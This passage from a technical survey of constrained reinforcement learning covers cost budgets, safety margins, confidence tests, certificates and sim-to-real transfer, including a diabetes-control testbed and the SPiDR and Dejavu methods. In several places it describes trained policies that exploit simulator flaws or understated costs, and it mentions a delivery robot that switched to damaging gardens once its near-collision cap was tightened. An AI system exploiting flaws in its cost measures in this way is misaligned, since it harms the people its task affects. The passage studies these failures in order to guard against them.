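In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, three algorithms combined with Sauté stayed within budget in every test episode, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some. The tests used policies from five training seeds, with 100 episodes each. On the double pendulum, an agent that could not see its remaining budget did much worse at the task and left much of the budget unused. In Safety Gym, agents trained with Sauté exceeded the budget in only a few episodes, while those trained with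 CPO and the Lagrangian algorithm did so regularly. Limiting the CVaR of the worst 1% of episodes was competitive in Safety Gym but failed on a robot-arm task.

Tetteh and Fleming's agents, which also had the budget included in their state, did much worse, perhaps because their tasks were harder. In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues set the budget equal to the average cost of an unconstrained agent, so an agent could meet the budget on average without changing its behaviour and only had to avoid the worst episodes. In Tetteh and Fleming's PointGoal1 task, even Lagrangian training left the average cost at about twice the budget.

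The penalty may also contribute to very high-cost episodes. The proof that Sauté keeps every episode within budget assumes an infinite penalty, but in practice the penalty is finite. Once the agent has overspent, it receives the same penalty at each step whether or not it commits further violations. With a budget of 25, an episode with 26 violations and one with 400 can therefore receive the same total penalty if both overspend at the same step. A penalty that grew with each further violation would give the agent a reason to stop. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses a different weakness. It adjusts the starting budget as the agent learns, to reduce violations during training.

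## Policies that settle at the budget, and safety margins

Even when the rule for adding up cost is sound, a trained policy usually ends up very close to the limit, with almost no slack to absorb errors in the measured cost. Designers can restore some slack by training against a stricter limit than the one that must hold. The gap between the two limits is the safety margin, and the size it needs depends on how many chances training has to find an error that understates the cost.

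### Why training spends the whole budget

Suppose the cost budget is 25. One policy has an average cost of 15 and an average reward of 20, and a second has an average cost of 65 and an average reward of 30. An agent that uses the second policy in one episode out of five and the first in the rest has an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 22, so it gets more reward than the first policy and still meets the budget. The same mixing works whenever a policy's average cost is below the budget and some higher-cost policy has a higher reward. The best constrained policy therefore uses the whole budget unless no higher-cost policy has a higher reward.

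Optimisation theory calls this complementary slackness. If π* is the best policy within the budget and λ* is the matching value of the Lagrange multiplier, then:

λ* × (J_C(π*) − d) = 0

At least one of the two factors must be zero. If λ* is zero, the constraint does not restrict the agent, because the policy with the most reward is already within budget. If λ* is positive, J_C(π*) equals d. The multiplier also gives the extra reward from one more unit of budget, which is 0.2 in the example (10 more reward for 50 more cost).

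The intended cost of any policy is its measured cost plus the error E(π), so for a policy that spends its whole budget:

J_H(π*) = d + E(π*)

When a policy settles at the budget, any understatement of cost becomes a violation of the same size. If the budget is 25 and the measured cost misses 3 units of harm per episode, a policy with a measured cost of 15 has a true cost of 18, which is still within the budget, but a policy with a measured cost of 25 has a true cost of 28, which is 3 over.

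Trained networks only approximate the best policy, but many settle near the cost limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was between 22.0 and 26.8 on eight of the nine. The paper's own method, also called CSPO, finished between 23.4 and 24.5 on five tasks and between 4.8 and 18.0 on the other four. On one of those four, a hopping robot task, CSPO earned almost three times the return of PPO-Lagrangian with a cost of 7.1 instead of 22.6, so an algorithm that trains badly can use most of its budget and still earn a low return.

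### Swings across the limit

During training, cost also swings above and below the limit because the multiplier adjusts late. The multiplier is at its lowest just as cost rises past the limit, and it may need many updates to grow large enough to bring cost down. When cost drops below the limit again, the multiplier is at its highest, so cost keeps falling and the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

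Belouadah and colleagues measured how long each violation lasted, in epochs of 20,000 steps. Depending on the task, PPO-Lagrangian took between 5 and 26 epochs on average to get back within budget, while CSPO took between 2 and 8. CSPO adds an immediate correction to the multiplier:

weight on cost = λ + αw × max(0, J_C − d)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The factor w is small where a slight change to the policy alters its cost a lot, which helps keep the correction from overshooting. CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, but it did not always have fewer violations. On a button-pressing task, it recorded 104 violations, compared with 83 for PPO-Lagrangian.

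The correction is zero whenever the policy is within budget, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. That is an advantage if the measured cost is accurate, but if it is not, CSPO returns the policy more quickly to a limit that is in the wrong place.

### Twenty options and one budget

Training selects for policies whose cost is underestimated, so the error at the limit is unlikely to be typical. Suppose the budget is 10 and an option has a true cost of 12. If the error in its estimated cost is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the option passes when the error is −2 or lower, which happens 16% of the time.

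Suppose there are 20 such options with independent errors. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so at least one passes about 97% of the time. If these options earn more reward than the safe ones, the agent will choose one that passed and exceed the budget by 2.

To bring the 97% down to 5%, the chance that any single option passes has to fall to about 0.26%, which corresponds to an error of 2.8 standard deviations, or 5.6. The options are already 2 over budget, so the margin has to supply the remaining 3.6. Designers would accept only options with an estimated cost of 6.4 or less. In general:

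margin = z × (standard deviation of the error) − (true excess over budget)

With 20 options, z is 2.8, and it rises as the number of options grows. The table gives the margin that keeps the chance of a violation at 5% when every option has a true cost of 12.

| Number of options | Error of 1 | Error of 2 | Error of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 11.1 |
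| 1,000 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of options and quickly with the size of the error. With an error of 4 and 100 options, it is larger than the budget, so even an option with an estimated cost of zero would fail, and only a better cost estimate would help. The slow growth down each column depends on the errors being normally distributed. If very large errors are more common than that, a longer search needs a much larger margin.

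Correlation between the errors reduces the effect of selection. If all 20 options share the same error, the chance that any passes is 16% again, and a margin of 1.3 is enough. But in that 16% of cases they all pass together, so comparing them will not reveal the mistake. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 65% and the required margin is 3.3, which is hardly less than the margin for independent errors.

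In reinforcement learning, each update picks a direction from a continuous range rather than a fixed list of options, and neighbouring policies share most of their errors, so we can't tell which row of the table applies. The example is more useful as a warning against basing a margin on a cost model's typical error. A margin of one standard deviation would be 2 here, and there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 options would pass.

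### A lower training budget

The simplest safety margin is to train with a lower budget than the actual limit, such as 20 when the limit is 25. This requires no change to the algorithm and absorbs part of the fluctuation around the limit. In earlier experiments, tighter budgets worked for robots on running tasks but not on navigation tasks.

A safety margin fails if the algorithm does not respond to the budget. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that learns from a fixed dataset and takes a cost target as an input. On eight navigation tasks, CDT exceeded the budget at every target they tried, down to a fifth of the budget (an 80% margin), and its actual cost barely changed with the target.

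### Confidence bounds on cost

A uniform margin treats well-known and unfamiliar behaviour alike. Cost pessimism instead adds a larger margin where there is less data. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, work this out for problems with a finite table of states and actions, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, DOPE+, replaces the cost of each action in each state with:

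average observed cost + R + U

R allows for noise in the observed costs. It equals √(L/N), where N is the number of visits so far and L is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem and the confidence required. If L is 17, an action with zero observed cost over 100 visits is treated as having a cost of 0.41. After 10,000 such visits, that falls to 0.04.

U covers errors in the model of how actions change the state, which can lead the agent to reach costly states more often than predicted even if every cost is correct. U is large enough that a policy that meets the budget under the inflated costs also meets it in reality. With high probability, DOPE+ then stays within budget in expectation in every episode, including those early in learning. This guarantee requires a baseline policy that the designers already know to be safe.

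The bound on lost reward depends on that baseline. It is proportional to 1/(budget − baseline cost), so with a budget of 10, the bound is five times as large for a baseline cost of 9 as for a baseline cost of 5. Yu and colleagues also reduce an earlier bound by a factor of √H, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

The constants are far too large for the formula to serve as a practical margin. For a problem with 20 states and 10 steps per episode, one term in U is about 100 billion divided by the number of visits, while no step can cost more than 1. The shape of the margin still carries over to larger problems. The margin should shrink with the square root of the amount of data and depend on the data for the behaviour the agent is about to choose. When visits can't be counted in a table, disagreement between several cost critics is a rough substitute for the counts.

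### A separate safety test

Designers can also leave training unchanged and test the finished policy on data that training never used. Seldonian algorithms, which must satisfy safety constraints with a stated confidence, make this test part of learning. They use one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on that policy's cost. If the bound is within budget, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

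The test has a built-in margin. Suppose the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, and the test uses 100 episodes. The standard error of the average is 3, and a 95% upper bound lies about 4.9 above the average. To pass against a budget of 25, the candidate must average 20.1 or less. With 400 episodes, it can average up to 22.5. The calculation does not depend on the number of policies considered during training, because none of them could adapt to the test data.

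However, the data used to set the margin must reflect the candidate policy's behavior. Training changes how often the agent visits states where the cost function understates harm, so a margin that was more than enough for an older policy can be far too small for the candidate.

In principle, reweighting can correct for this by counting each old episode in proportion to how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce it. But these weights multiply over the steps of an episode. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 100 actions, the episode gets a weight of about 14,000, and a few episodes dominate the estimate. Reweighting also can't correct for behaviour that the old policy never showed.

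Reusing a test causes a problem similar to choosing among 20 options. If a candidate fails, engineers may retrain and test again on the same data. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate, 20 independent attempts would pass at least one 64% of the time. Engineers who plan for 20 attempts can limit the chance of error to 0.25% on each, which again requires a bound about 2.8 standard errors above the average. This correction works if they see only whether each candidate passed and stop at the first pass. If they also see which test episodes went badly and retrain to fix those, they are training on the test data, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

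### Penalties that start before the limit

Some recent training methods try to keep the policy away from the limit in the first place. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that many penalty methods do nothing until the policy has already exceeded its budget. In their algorithm, IP3O, the penalty depends on x, the measured cost minus the budget:

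- over budget, the penalty is ηx
- within budget, it is ηα(e^(x/α) − 1)

The second expression is negative, so it rewards the agent for lowering its cost further. The reward levels off at ηα, which prevents the agent from abandoning its task to collect more reward.

The formula implies a definite margin. The agent gains by lowering its cost until one more unit of cost would bring as much reward as it adds in penalty. If one unit of cost buys λ units of reward near the limit, this happens at a distance of α × ln(η/λ) below the budget. With η at 20, the value in the experiments, and λ at 1, the margin is 0.3 when α is 0.1, 1.5 when α is 0.5 and 3.0 when α is 1. (Noisy estimates and clipped updates make the real stopping point less exact.)

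The experiments fit this pattern. On two running robots with a budget of 25, setting α to 0.1 earned more reward but led to frequent violations, while 0.5 gave the best compliance with a reasonable reward. Raising α above 0.5 brought no significant improvement. Hazra and colleagues used 0.1 in the navigation tasks, and the policy frequently violated the constraint there too. They report these results as learning curves, without a table of final costs.

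One of their theorems states that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. This is false if η is larger than λ, because the agent then gains by moving slightly below the limit. They acknowledge this in their appendix, where they write that the penalty limits the reward the agent can reach. Moving below the limit is an advantage in a method meant to leave a margin. The weakness is that the margin depends on η, α and the value of cost to the agent, none of which is related to the size of the errors in the measured cost.

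Augmented Lagrangian methods also react before the limit, as Belouadah and colleagues explain. Their weight on cost is:

max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d))

With λ at 2 and ρ at 0.2, the weight is zero when cost is 10 below the budget, 1 when it is 5 below and 2 at the limit. This gradual rise steadies training but doesn't create a safety margin. These methods are designed to reach the same best policy as the original problem, so the policy still settles at the limit. One of them, APPO, finished with a cost between 23.1 and 25.3 on seven of the nine tasks.

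### What recent certificates cover

Haroon and Fleming certify the data that a policy learns from, meaning that they make a statement about its safety that holds with a known probability. Their method first learns to score whole trajectories from comparisons of short clips, in which a labeller says which clip is safer. It then draws 200 trajectories at random and checks whether each one exceeded its budget. It uses the results to search for a score threshold above which at most 25% of trajectories are unsafe. The probability of certifying a threshold that fails this requirement is at most 10%. The policy learns by imitating the trajectories that score above the threshold.

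The method tests many thresholds on the same 200 labels without lowering its confidence level. It starts with the strictest, moves to looser ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. This works only because the order was chosen before anyone saw the labels.

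Across 15 tasks, the resulting policies met the budget on 12, though the method issued a certificate on only four. On the other 11, it used a cautious selection without a guarantee. For the four certified tasks, Haroon and Fleming also retrained CDT on the certified data, and all 36 runs were within budget. On two of those tasks, both in navigation, CDT had exceeded the budget by almost 50% when trained on all the data. Removing dangerous examples kept CDT within budget, which lowering the cost target had not done.

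A policy trained on mostly safe data can still be unsafe. In a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20, with large differences between training runs. The 10% limit on the error rate applies to all draws, including those where the method issues no certificate, so it does not limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong. In repeated draws for a walking robot, the method issued a certificate less than 1% of the time, and every one was wrong, but the overall error rate was still well within 10%.

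Haroon and Fleming therefore also tested the finished policies directly, by computing an upper bound on their average cost in new episodes. For 10 of the 15 tasks, this test certified the policies from every training run. It gives the stronger assurance, but it requires running a policy that may be unsafe.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, bound the probability that a trajectory breaks a safety rule. They sample 1,000 trajectories and fit two barrier functions, one strict and one lenient, to a compressed representation of the states. They treat states that only the lenient function accepts as uncertain, and train the agent further from starting points that tend to lead there. They then compute new bounds for the new policy. The table gives the lower and upper bounds, at a stated error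 probability of 0.001.

| Stage | Ant (four-legged robot) | CartPole (balancing a pole) |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| After targeted training | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| After ordinary further training | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

The formula for the bound includes a correction for choosing the barrier function based on the sampled trajectories. The correction grows with the number of violations in the sample and with the number of parameters in the function, because a more flexible function can fit the sample by chance. If 50 of 1,000 trajectories broke the rule and the function had 21 parameters, the bound would be 0.10, twice the observed rate.

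Targeted training narrowed the bounds considerably, but an upper bound of 0.15 still allows a violation in about one in seven trajectories. Prashant and Easwaran also assume that trajectories in deployment follow the same distribution as those in training.

### The price of a margin and the errors it cannot absorb

A small margin lowers the reward by about λ* times its size. In the example with two policies, where λ* is 0.2, a margin of 3.6 lowers the reward from 22 to about 21.3. Because an agent can mix policies, each further unit of margin lowers the reward by at least as much as the one before.

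Real methods may lose more reward to a safety margin, since they do not find the best policy at each budget. On one of Haroon and Fleming's navigation tasks, a policy that imitated the whole dataset was already within the budget of 25, with a cost of 22.4 and a reward of 15.6. Their filter lowered the cost to 7.9 and the reward to 8.5. The trade was much better on a running task, where the filter cut the cost from 106 to 3, against a budget of 20, and the reward fell by only 18%.

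A margin works if there is a limit to how far the measured cost can understate the harm. If the cost function always registers at least 80% of the harm in a step, a training budget of 20 keeps the total harm within 25 (20 divided by 0.8) for every policy that meets the budget. If the cost function can understate the harm in each step by up to 0.01, an episode of 1,000 steps needs a margin of 10. Both guarantees hold however strongly the policy is optimised, because the limits apply at every step and not just on average over a test set.

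Even a budget of zero does not limit harmful steps whose measured cost is zero, whether a classifier misses them or the cost function omits that kind of harm. A larger safety margin may make such steps more common, as with the delivery robot that switched to damaging gardens when its designers tightened the cap on near-collisions.

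## Constraints that fail under distribution shift and sim-to-real transfer

A safety margin protects against underestimating harm by a limited amount, but designers can estimate that amount only in environments they can observe, and the policy may later run in a different one. Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. A common case is sim-to-real transfer, in which an agent learns in a simulator and then controls a physical system.

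### Three kinds of shift

A delivery robot trained in a simulated office building may encounter states after deployment that were absent from training, such as a ramp. The dynamics may also change, so that the robot travels further on a wet floor after the same braking command. Or the relation between state and harm may change. If one corridor becomes a hospital ward, driving through it at full speed does more harm, even though the robot moves as it did in training.

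These shifts affect the cost log differently. On a wet floor, a correct cost function still counts the extra collisions, so the log shows the problem once the robot is in use. In the new hospital ward, the old cost function scores behavior as it did before, so the log doesn't show the problem until someone changes the function. On the ramp, a hand-written cost based on distance to people will probably still work, whereas a learned cost model has to extrapolate. One shift can also cause another, as when a wet floor makes the robot slide into places it never reached in training.

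### How model error turns into cost

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a bound on the gap between simulated and real cost. If J_C(π) is the real discounted cost of a policy and J_sim(π) its simulated one, then:

J_C(π) ≤ J_sim(π) + c_max/(1 − γ) × [ε_0 + γ ε_T(π)/(1 − γ)]

Here c_max is the highest cost of a single step, and γ is the discount factor for cost. ε_T(π) is the difference between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state, averaged over the steps the policy takes in simulation. A value of 0.01 roughly means that the real and simulated next states differ in about one step in a hundred. ε_0 is the corresponding difference for starting states.

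The table shows how quickly the bound loosens, assuming that a harmful step has a cost of 1, the starting states match, and the budget allows harm on 10% of steps.

| Discount factor | Budget | Possible extra cost, model error 0.001 | Possible extra cost, model error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 999 | 9,990 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the budget ten times as large but the possible extra cost 110 times as large, because over a longer horizon the simulator can be wrong at more steps and each error has longer to do harm. With a discount factor of 0.999, the total cost cannot exceed 1,000, so the bound on the extra cost is already useless if the simulator is wrong on one step in a thousand.

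This is a worst case, partly because it treats all wrong predictions as equally bad. If a simulator always places a robot one millimetre from where it really ends up, ε_T is 1. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far off the predictions are. Its bound on the extra cost is γL/(1 − γ) times the average distance, where L is the most that the policy's future cost can change per unit of distance. If L is 5 per metre and γ is 0.99, a one-millimetre error adds at most 0.5. But at the top of a staircase, a millimetre may separate a future cost of zero from one of 100, which would make L at least 100,000 per metre.

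Both bounds average the model error over the steps of a particular policy, so they depend on the policy as well as the simulator. A simulator can be accurate on the engineers' test runs but inaccurate in the states the trained policy visits most often.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, find a similar dependence for a stricter rule, under which the system must never leave a safe region. They train a policy on a simplified model, for example one in which a drone immediately takes on whatever tilt the policy commands. In the full model, a low-level controller has to produce that tilt and lags behind. If the policy stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ in the simplified model, the probability in the full model is at least:

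1 − δ − κ(e_0 + βD)/(1 − α)

D is the total change in commanded tilt over the flight, and e_0 is the initial tracking error. The constants α and β measure how slowly the controller catches up, and κ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's path. With illustrative values of δ = 0.01, κ = 0.1, β = 0.5, D = 1 and e_0 = 0, the guaranteed probability is 89% if α = 0.5 but 49% if α = 0.9. A policy that earns reward through abrupt manoeuvres has a larger D, and the simplified model assigns no cost to the resulting lag.

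### Fragile policies and exploited simulators

A policy that becomes unsafe after a distribution shift may be fragile rather than exploitative. Suppose a simulator gives a warehouse robot too much grip on painted floor markings. A fragile policy skids on the real floor because its route happens to cross the markings, whereas an exploitative policy skids because it learned in training to drive over them, since fast turns there earn reward and incur no cost in the simulator.

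As and colleagues give an example in which a small simulation error is enough to make a policy violate its constraint. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost at every later step. With one choice of numbers, the first action leads there 55% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality, and the second 50% and 55%. If the budget allows exactly 55%, training selects the first action, which is over budget in reality. The policy fails because its simulated cost was already at the budget, which left no margin for error. As and colleagues comment that model mismatch may draw a policy to regions where the simulator understates cost, but their example does not show this, because the simulator understates the probability for both actions by the same five points.

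To detect exploitation, engineers could save the policy at intervals during training, run each version under close supervision and measure the simulator's prediction errors along its route. If those errors grow with further training while simulated cost stays within budget, training may be selecting for them. But the errors could also grow because agents tend to move faster as they learn, and fast motion is harder to simulate. Comparison with a second agent trained on reward alone would help distinguish these explanations, because understated cost doesn't affect that agent's training. If the constrained agent makes more of its turns on the markings than the second agent does, the constraint is probably the cause.

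Engineers could also correct how the simulator models grip and retrain. Retraining should make a fragile policy safe again with little loss of reward. If the reward falls sharply under the same cost budget, much of the original reward probably came from the simulator's flaw.

### The diabetes testbed

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies a shift in dynamics that every medical controller faces, because patients' bodies respond differently to the same dose. Its simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one. The agent sees glucose readings, recent insulin and meals, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rate. It recommends insulin doses and food. The cost penalises overly frequent interventions and forecast glucose risk, weighting low glucose more heavily than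 high.

Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms for each diabetes type and each of three age groups (children, adolescents and adults), for a total of 72 settings. They trained each policy on one patient in day-long simulations, then tested it without retraining on other patients for seven days.

The main measure is Time in Range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A second measure, the risk index, is higher when glucose is dangerously low or high. The safety targets were a Time in Range above 80% and a risk index below 5. In the table, the risk index is in brackets, and the last three columns give the change in Time in Range, in percentage points, when a safety filter checked the policy's actions.

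| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Filter, type 1 | Filter, type 2 with pump | Filter, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% (4.1) | 76.7% (5.7) | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% (3.3) | 77.7% (5.9) | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% (3.5) | 75.4% (6.3) | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% (4.1) | 74.5% (6.1) | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% (4.1) | 75.2% (6.2) | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
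| RCPO | 83.0% (4.7) | 74.1% (6.4) | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% (4.8) | 74.4% (6.6) | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% (20.3) | 38.8% (20.0) | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven algorithms that met both targets on the training patients missed both on unseen patients. Time in Range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. PCPO had already failed in training.

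The drop is too consistent to be explained by one algorithm, but its cause is less clear. The training patients might have been easier to treat. PCPO did no worse on the unseen patients, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because its policy was already so bad that it had little room to get worse. Errors may also have built up over the longer test. A one-day test on new patients would isolate the effect of physiology, and training on a second patient and testing on the first would show whether the first was easy. Even then, the result might only show that the policies were tuned to one patient's physiology. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether stronger training widened the gap.

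### What the diabetes filter recovered and what it assumes

The filter, which Kwon and colleagues call a predictive shield, pairs each of the policy's most probable insulin doses with every possible meal size. A learned model forecasts two hours of glucose for each combination. The filter lowers the probability of any combination whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the filter blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates regardless of the forecast.

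The gains of 13 to 14 points that Kwon and colleagues highlight come from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in type 2 patients with pumps. For the same two algorithms, the gains in the other groups were between 4 and 8 points. Kwon and colleagues give an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, but their eight results average 4.5. (The six algorithms that improved average about 6.1.)

The filter still raised the number of combinations of algorithm and diabetes type that met both safety targets from 2 to 14 out of 24, going by the reported changes. In patients without pumps, however, glucose varied more with the filter than without it for three of the algorithms. A simpler filter with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose too aggressively, which caused low glucose, then recommended food, which started the cycle again.

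The filter's safety theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the patient's true glucose by more than ε during the two hours. The threshold of 80 mg/dL is 10 above the clinical limit of 70, so ε is 10 mg/dL. In tests the forecasts had an average error of 2.8 mg/dL, but an average over typical doses does not establish how often the worst error in a forecast exceeds 10. The theorem also applies to one action at a time, whereas the filter compares many. If each of ten candidates' forecasts has a 1% chance of being too high by more than ε, the chance that at least one forecast is can be as high as 10%.

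The forecasting model adapts to a patient by mixing a fixed set of learned glucose responses, with weights fitted to that patient's recent data. This method depends on some mixture of those responses describing the new patient, and on the recent data being enough to identify that mixture. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress can invalidate the forecast.

The filter as implemented also departs from the theorem in two ways. It makes actions with dangerous forecasts less likely but does not rule them out, and it turns its forecasts off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because they caused overreactions in that range. The policies at least could not learn the filter's weaknesses, because Kwon and colleagues added it after training.

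### Adding cost where simulators disagree

Domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a policy for unknown dynamics, trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different values for properties such as friction or mass. Applied to a CMDP, it requires the average cost over all versions to stay within budget, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still be dangerous in one version. For example, a policy that has a cost of 10 on each of nine simulated floors and 100 on the tenth meets a budget of 25 because its average cost is 19, but the real floor may resemble the tenth.

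As and colleagues' method, SPiDR, changes only the cost that this procedure uses:

1. The program samples a set of simulators and runs the policy in each.
2. At each step, it gives the current state and action to a further group of n simulators with other physical settings, and each predicts the next state.
3. It calculates the variance of the predictions for each component of the state (a position or a speed, for example) and adds these variances to get v.
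4. It replaces the cost c with c + λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and is not the Lagrange multiplier.
5. An ordinary constrained algorithm trains on the new cost with the original budget.

If four simulators predict speeds of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 metres per second after a turn, the variance is 0.025. With λ at 10, this adds 0.25 to the turn's cost. The agent can still take the turn, but it then has less of its cost budget left for other actions.

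The guarantee follows from the Wasserstein bound. If the penalty at every step is at least as large as the extra cost that model error can cause there, a policy within the penalised budget is also within budget on the real system. Nobody can measure the true error before deployment, so SPiDR uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute. This substitute works only if the real dynamics are close to the simulated ones and the simulators disagree by at least a minimum amount everywhere. If every simulator overestimates the robot's grip on painted markings, they agree with one another, and the penalty vanishes there despite the model error.

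On hardware, As and colleagues tested a remote-controlled race car in five trials and a four-legged robot in ten. SPiDR met the constraint on both. Domain randomisation met it in simulation but violated it badly on the real machines. The car trained with it also did worse at the task, because it drove too fast and overshot the target. RAMU, a robust method with its default settings, completed only 12% of the walking trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed them all.

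SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks where a second simulator stood in for the real system, while ordinary training and domain randomisation failed to do so on any of them. SPiDR was also the only method to meet the constraint in the hardest case, a race car whose training simulator lacked some physical effects present in the test. In the three tasks where the number of simulators per prediction was varied, eight were enough for safety, and using up to 32 added little computing time.

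Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, tested SPiDR independently and found it less fully successful. They trained agents in 2,048 simulated environments and tested them in 64 others with different conditions. The tasks were navigation, with a budget of 10, and driving, with a budget of 20.

| Method | Navigation: training cost | Navigation: test cost | Navigation: test reward | Driving: test cost |
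|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 9.7 | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.6 | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 10.0 | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 |

SPiDR removed almost all of the excess cost in navigation, but it ended slightly over budget and earned about half the reward of domain randomisation. Its agent sometimes stopped moving. Han and Feng were comparing SPiDR with their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its designers would have. In navigation, the agent trained with domain randomisation earned more reward in the test than in training (83 against 61), while its cost almost quadrupled. The higher reward means it had evidently not just lost control of the robot, but does not establish that it was exploiting the simulator.

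Han and Feng's method tries to identify the new environment from the agent's first experiences there. At first the agent judges actions by the high end of their predicted costs, and it becomes less cautious as its estimate of the environment improves. Without this cautious start, the agent exceeded the budget early. The method assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the simulated ones and stays fixed. Simulations also determine how quickly the agent may become less cautious, so an error shared by all the simulators could make it do so too soon.

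### What each method assumes about the real system

A robust CMDP replaces the average over simulators with the worst case. Designers choose a set U of possible dynamics, and the policy must satisfy:

highest J_C(π) over all dynamics in U ≤ d

This would reject the policy that costs 100 on one floor in ten. The protection covers every system in U, however unlikely, but it extends to the real system only if that system is in U. A small U may leave out the real system, while a large U can rule out every useful policy. As and colleagues point out that the dynamics that are worst for cost may differ from those that are worst for reward, so the algorithm has to search for two worst cases at once. Some recent algorithms have proofs of safety, but As and colleagues consider such methods hard to scale.

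| Method | What must be true of the real system | An error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | The policy's real cost is no higher than its simulated average | The real system is one of the costly versions |
| Robust CMDP | The real dynamics belong to the chosen set | The set leaves out a relevant effect |
| SPiDR | Simulators disagree wherever they are wrong | All the simulators share a mistake |

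Robustness and pessimism reduce an agent's incentive to exploit errors that the designers' range of simulators exposes, but they give it no reason to avoid an error shared by every simulator in that range. Both methods also depend on the cost function still being correct after deployment.

### Testing each policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess test each new policy on real data, so they don't have to assume anything about the simulator's accuracy. Their method, Dejavu, needs a baseline policy that already runs safely on the real system. A candidate to replace it is trained in a simulator, and the test estimates the candidate's real cost before it acts on the real system.

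The estimate reweights the baseline's trajectories. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the baseline to take the first action and 0.5 times as likely to take the second, the cost after the second action gets a weight of 0.6. The transitions in these trajectories come from the real system, so a policy gains no advantage in the test from having learned to exploit the simulator.

The test then places a series of imaginary bets that the candidate's cost is below the budget. Let m be the budget and Y the reweighted cost of one trajectory, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with capital of 1 and updates it after each trajectory:

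new capital = old capital × [1 + b(m − Y)]

Here b is the size of the bet. If the candidate's average cost is really at or above m, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence of safety at the 5% level, and engineers can stop collecting data as soon as it happens. If m is 0.2, every trajectory has a rescaled cost of 0.1 and b is 0.5, the capital grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 trajectories. With a cost of 0.15 it takes 122. (The full test also subtracts an allowance for costs beyond the end of each trajectory from the budget.)

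A system that keeps replacing its policy runs many such tests, and with a fixed error rate for each, it would almost certainly make an error eventually. Dejavu therefore sets one error probability for the whole lifetime and divides it among the tests in shrinking fractions of one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, which sum to one. When a candidate passes, its test's fraction goes to the next test. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which concerns whether an unsafe policy is ever deployed. Passing a safe candidate isn't an error, and if the candidate was unsafe, the failure has already happened and its probability is already in the total.

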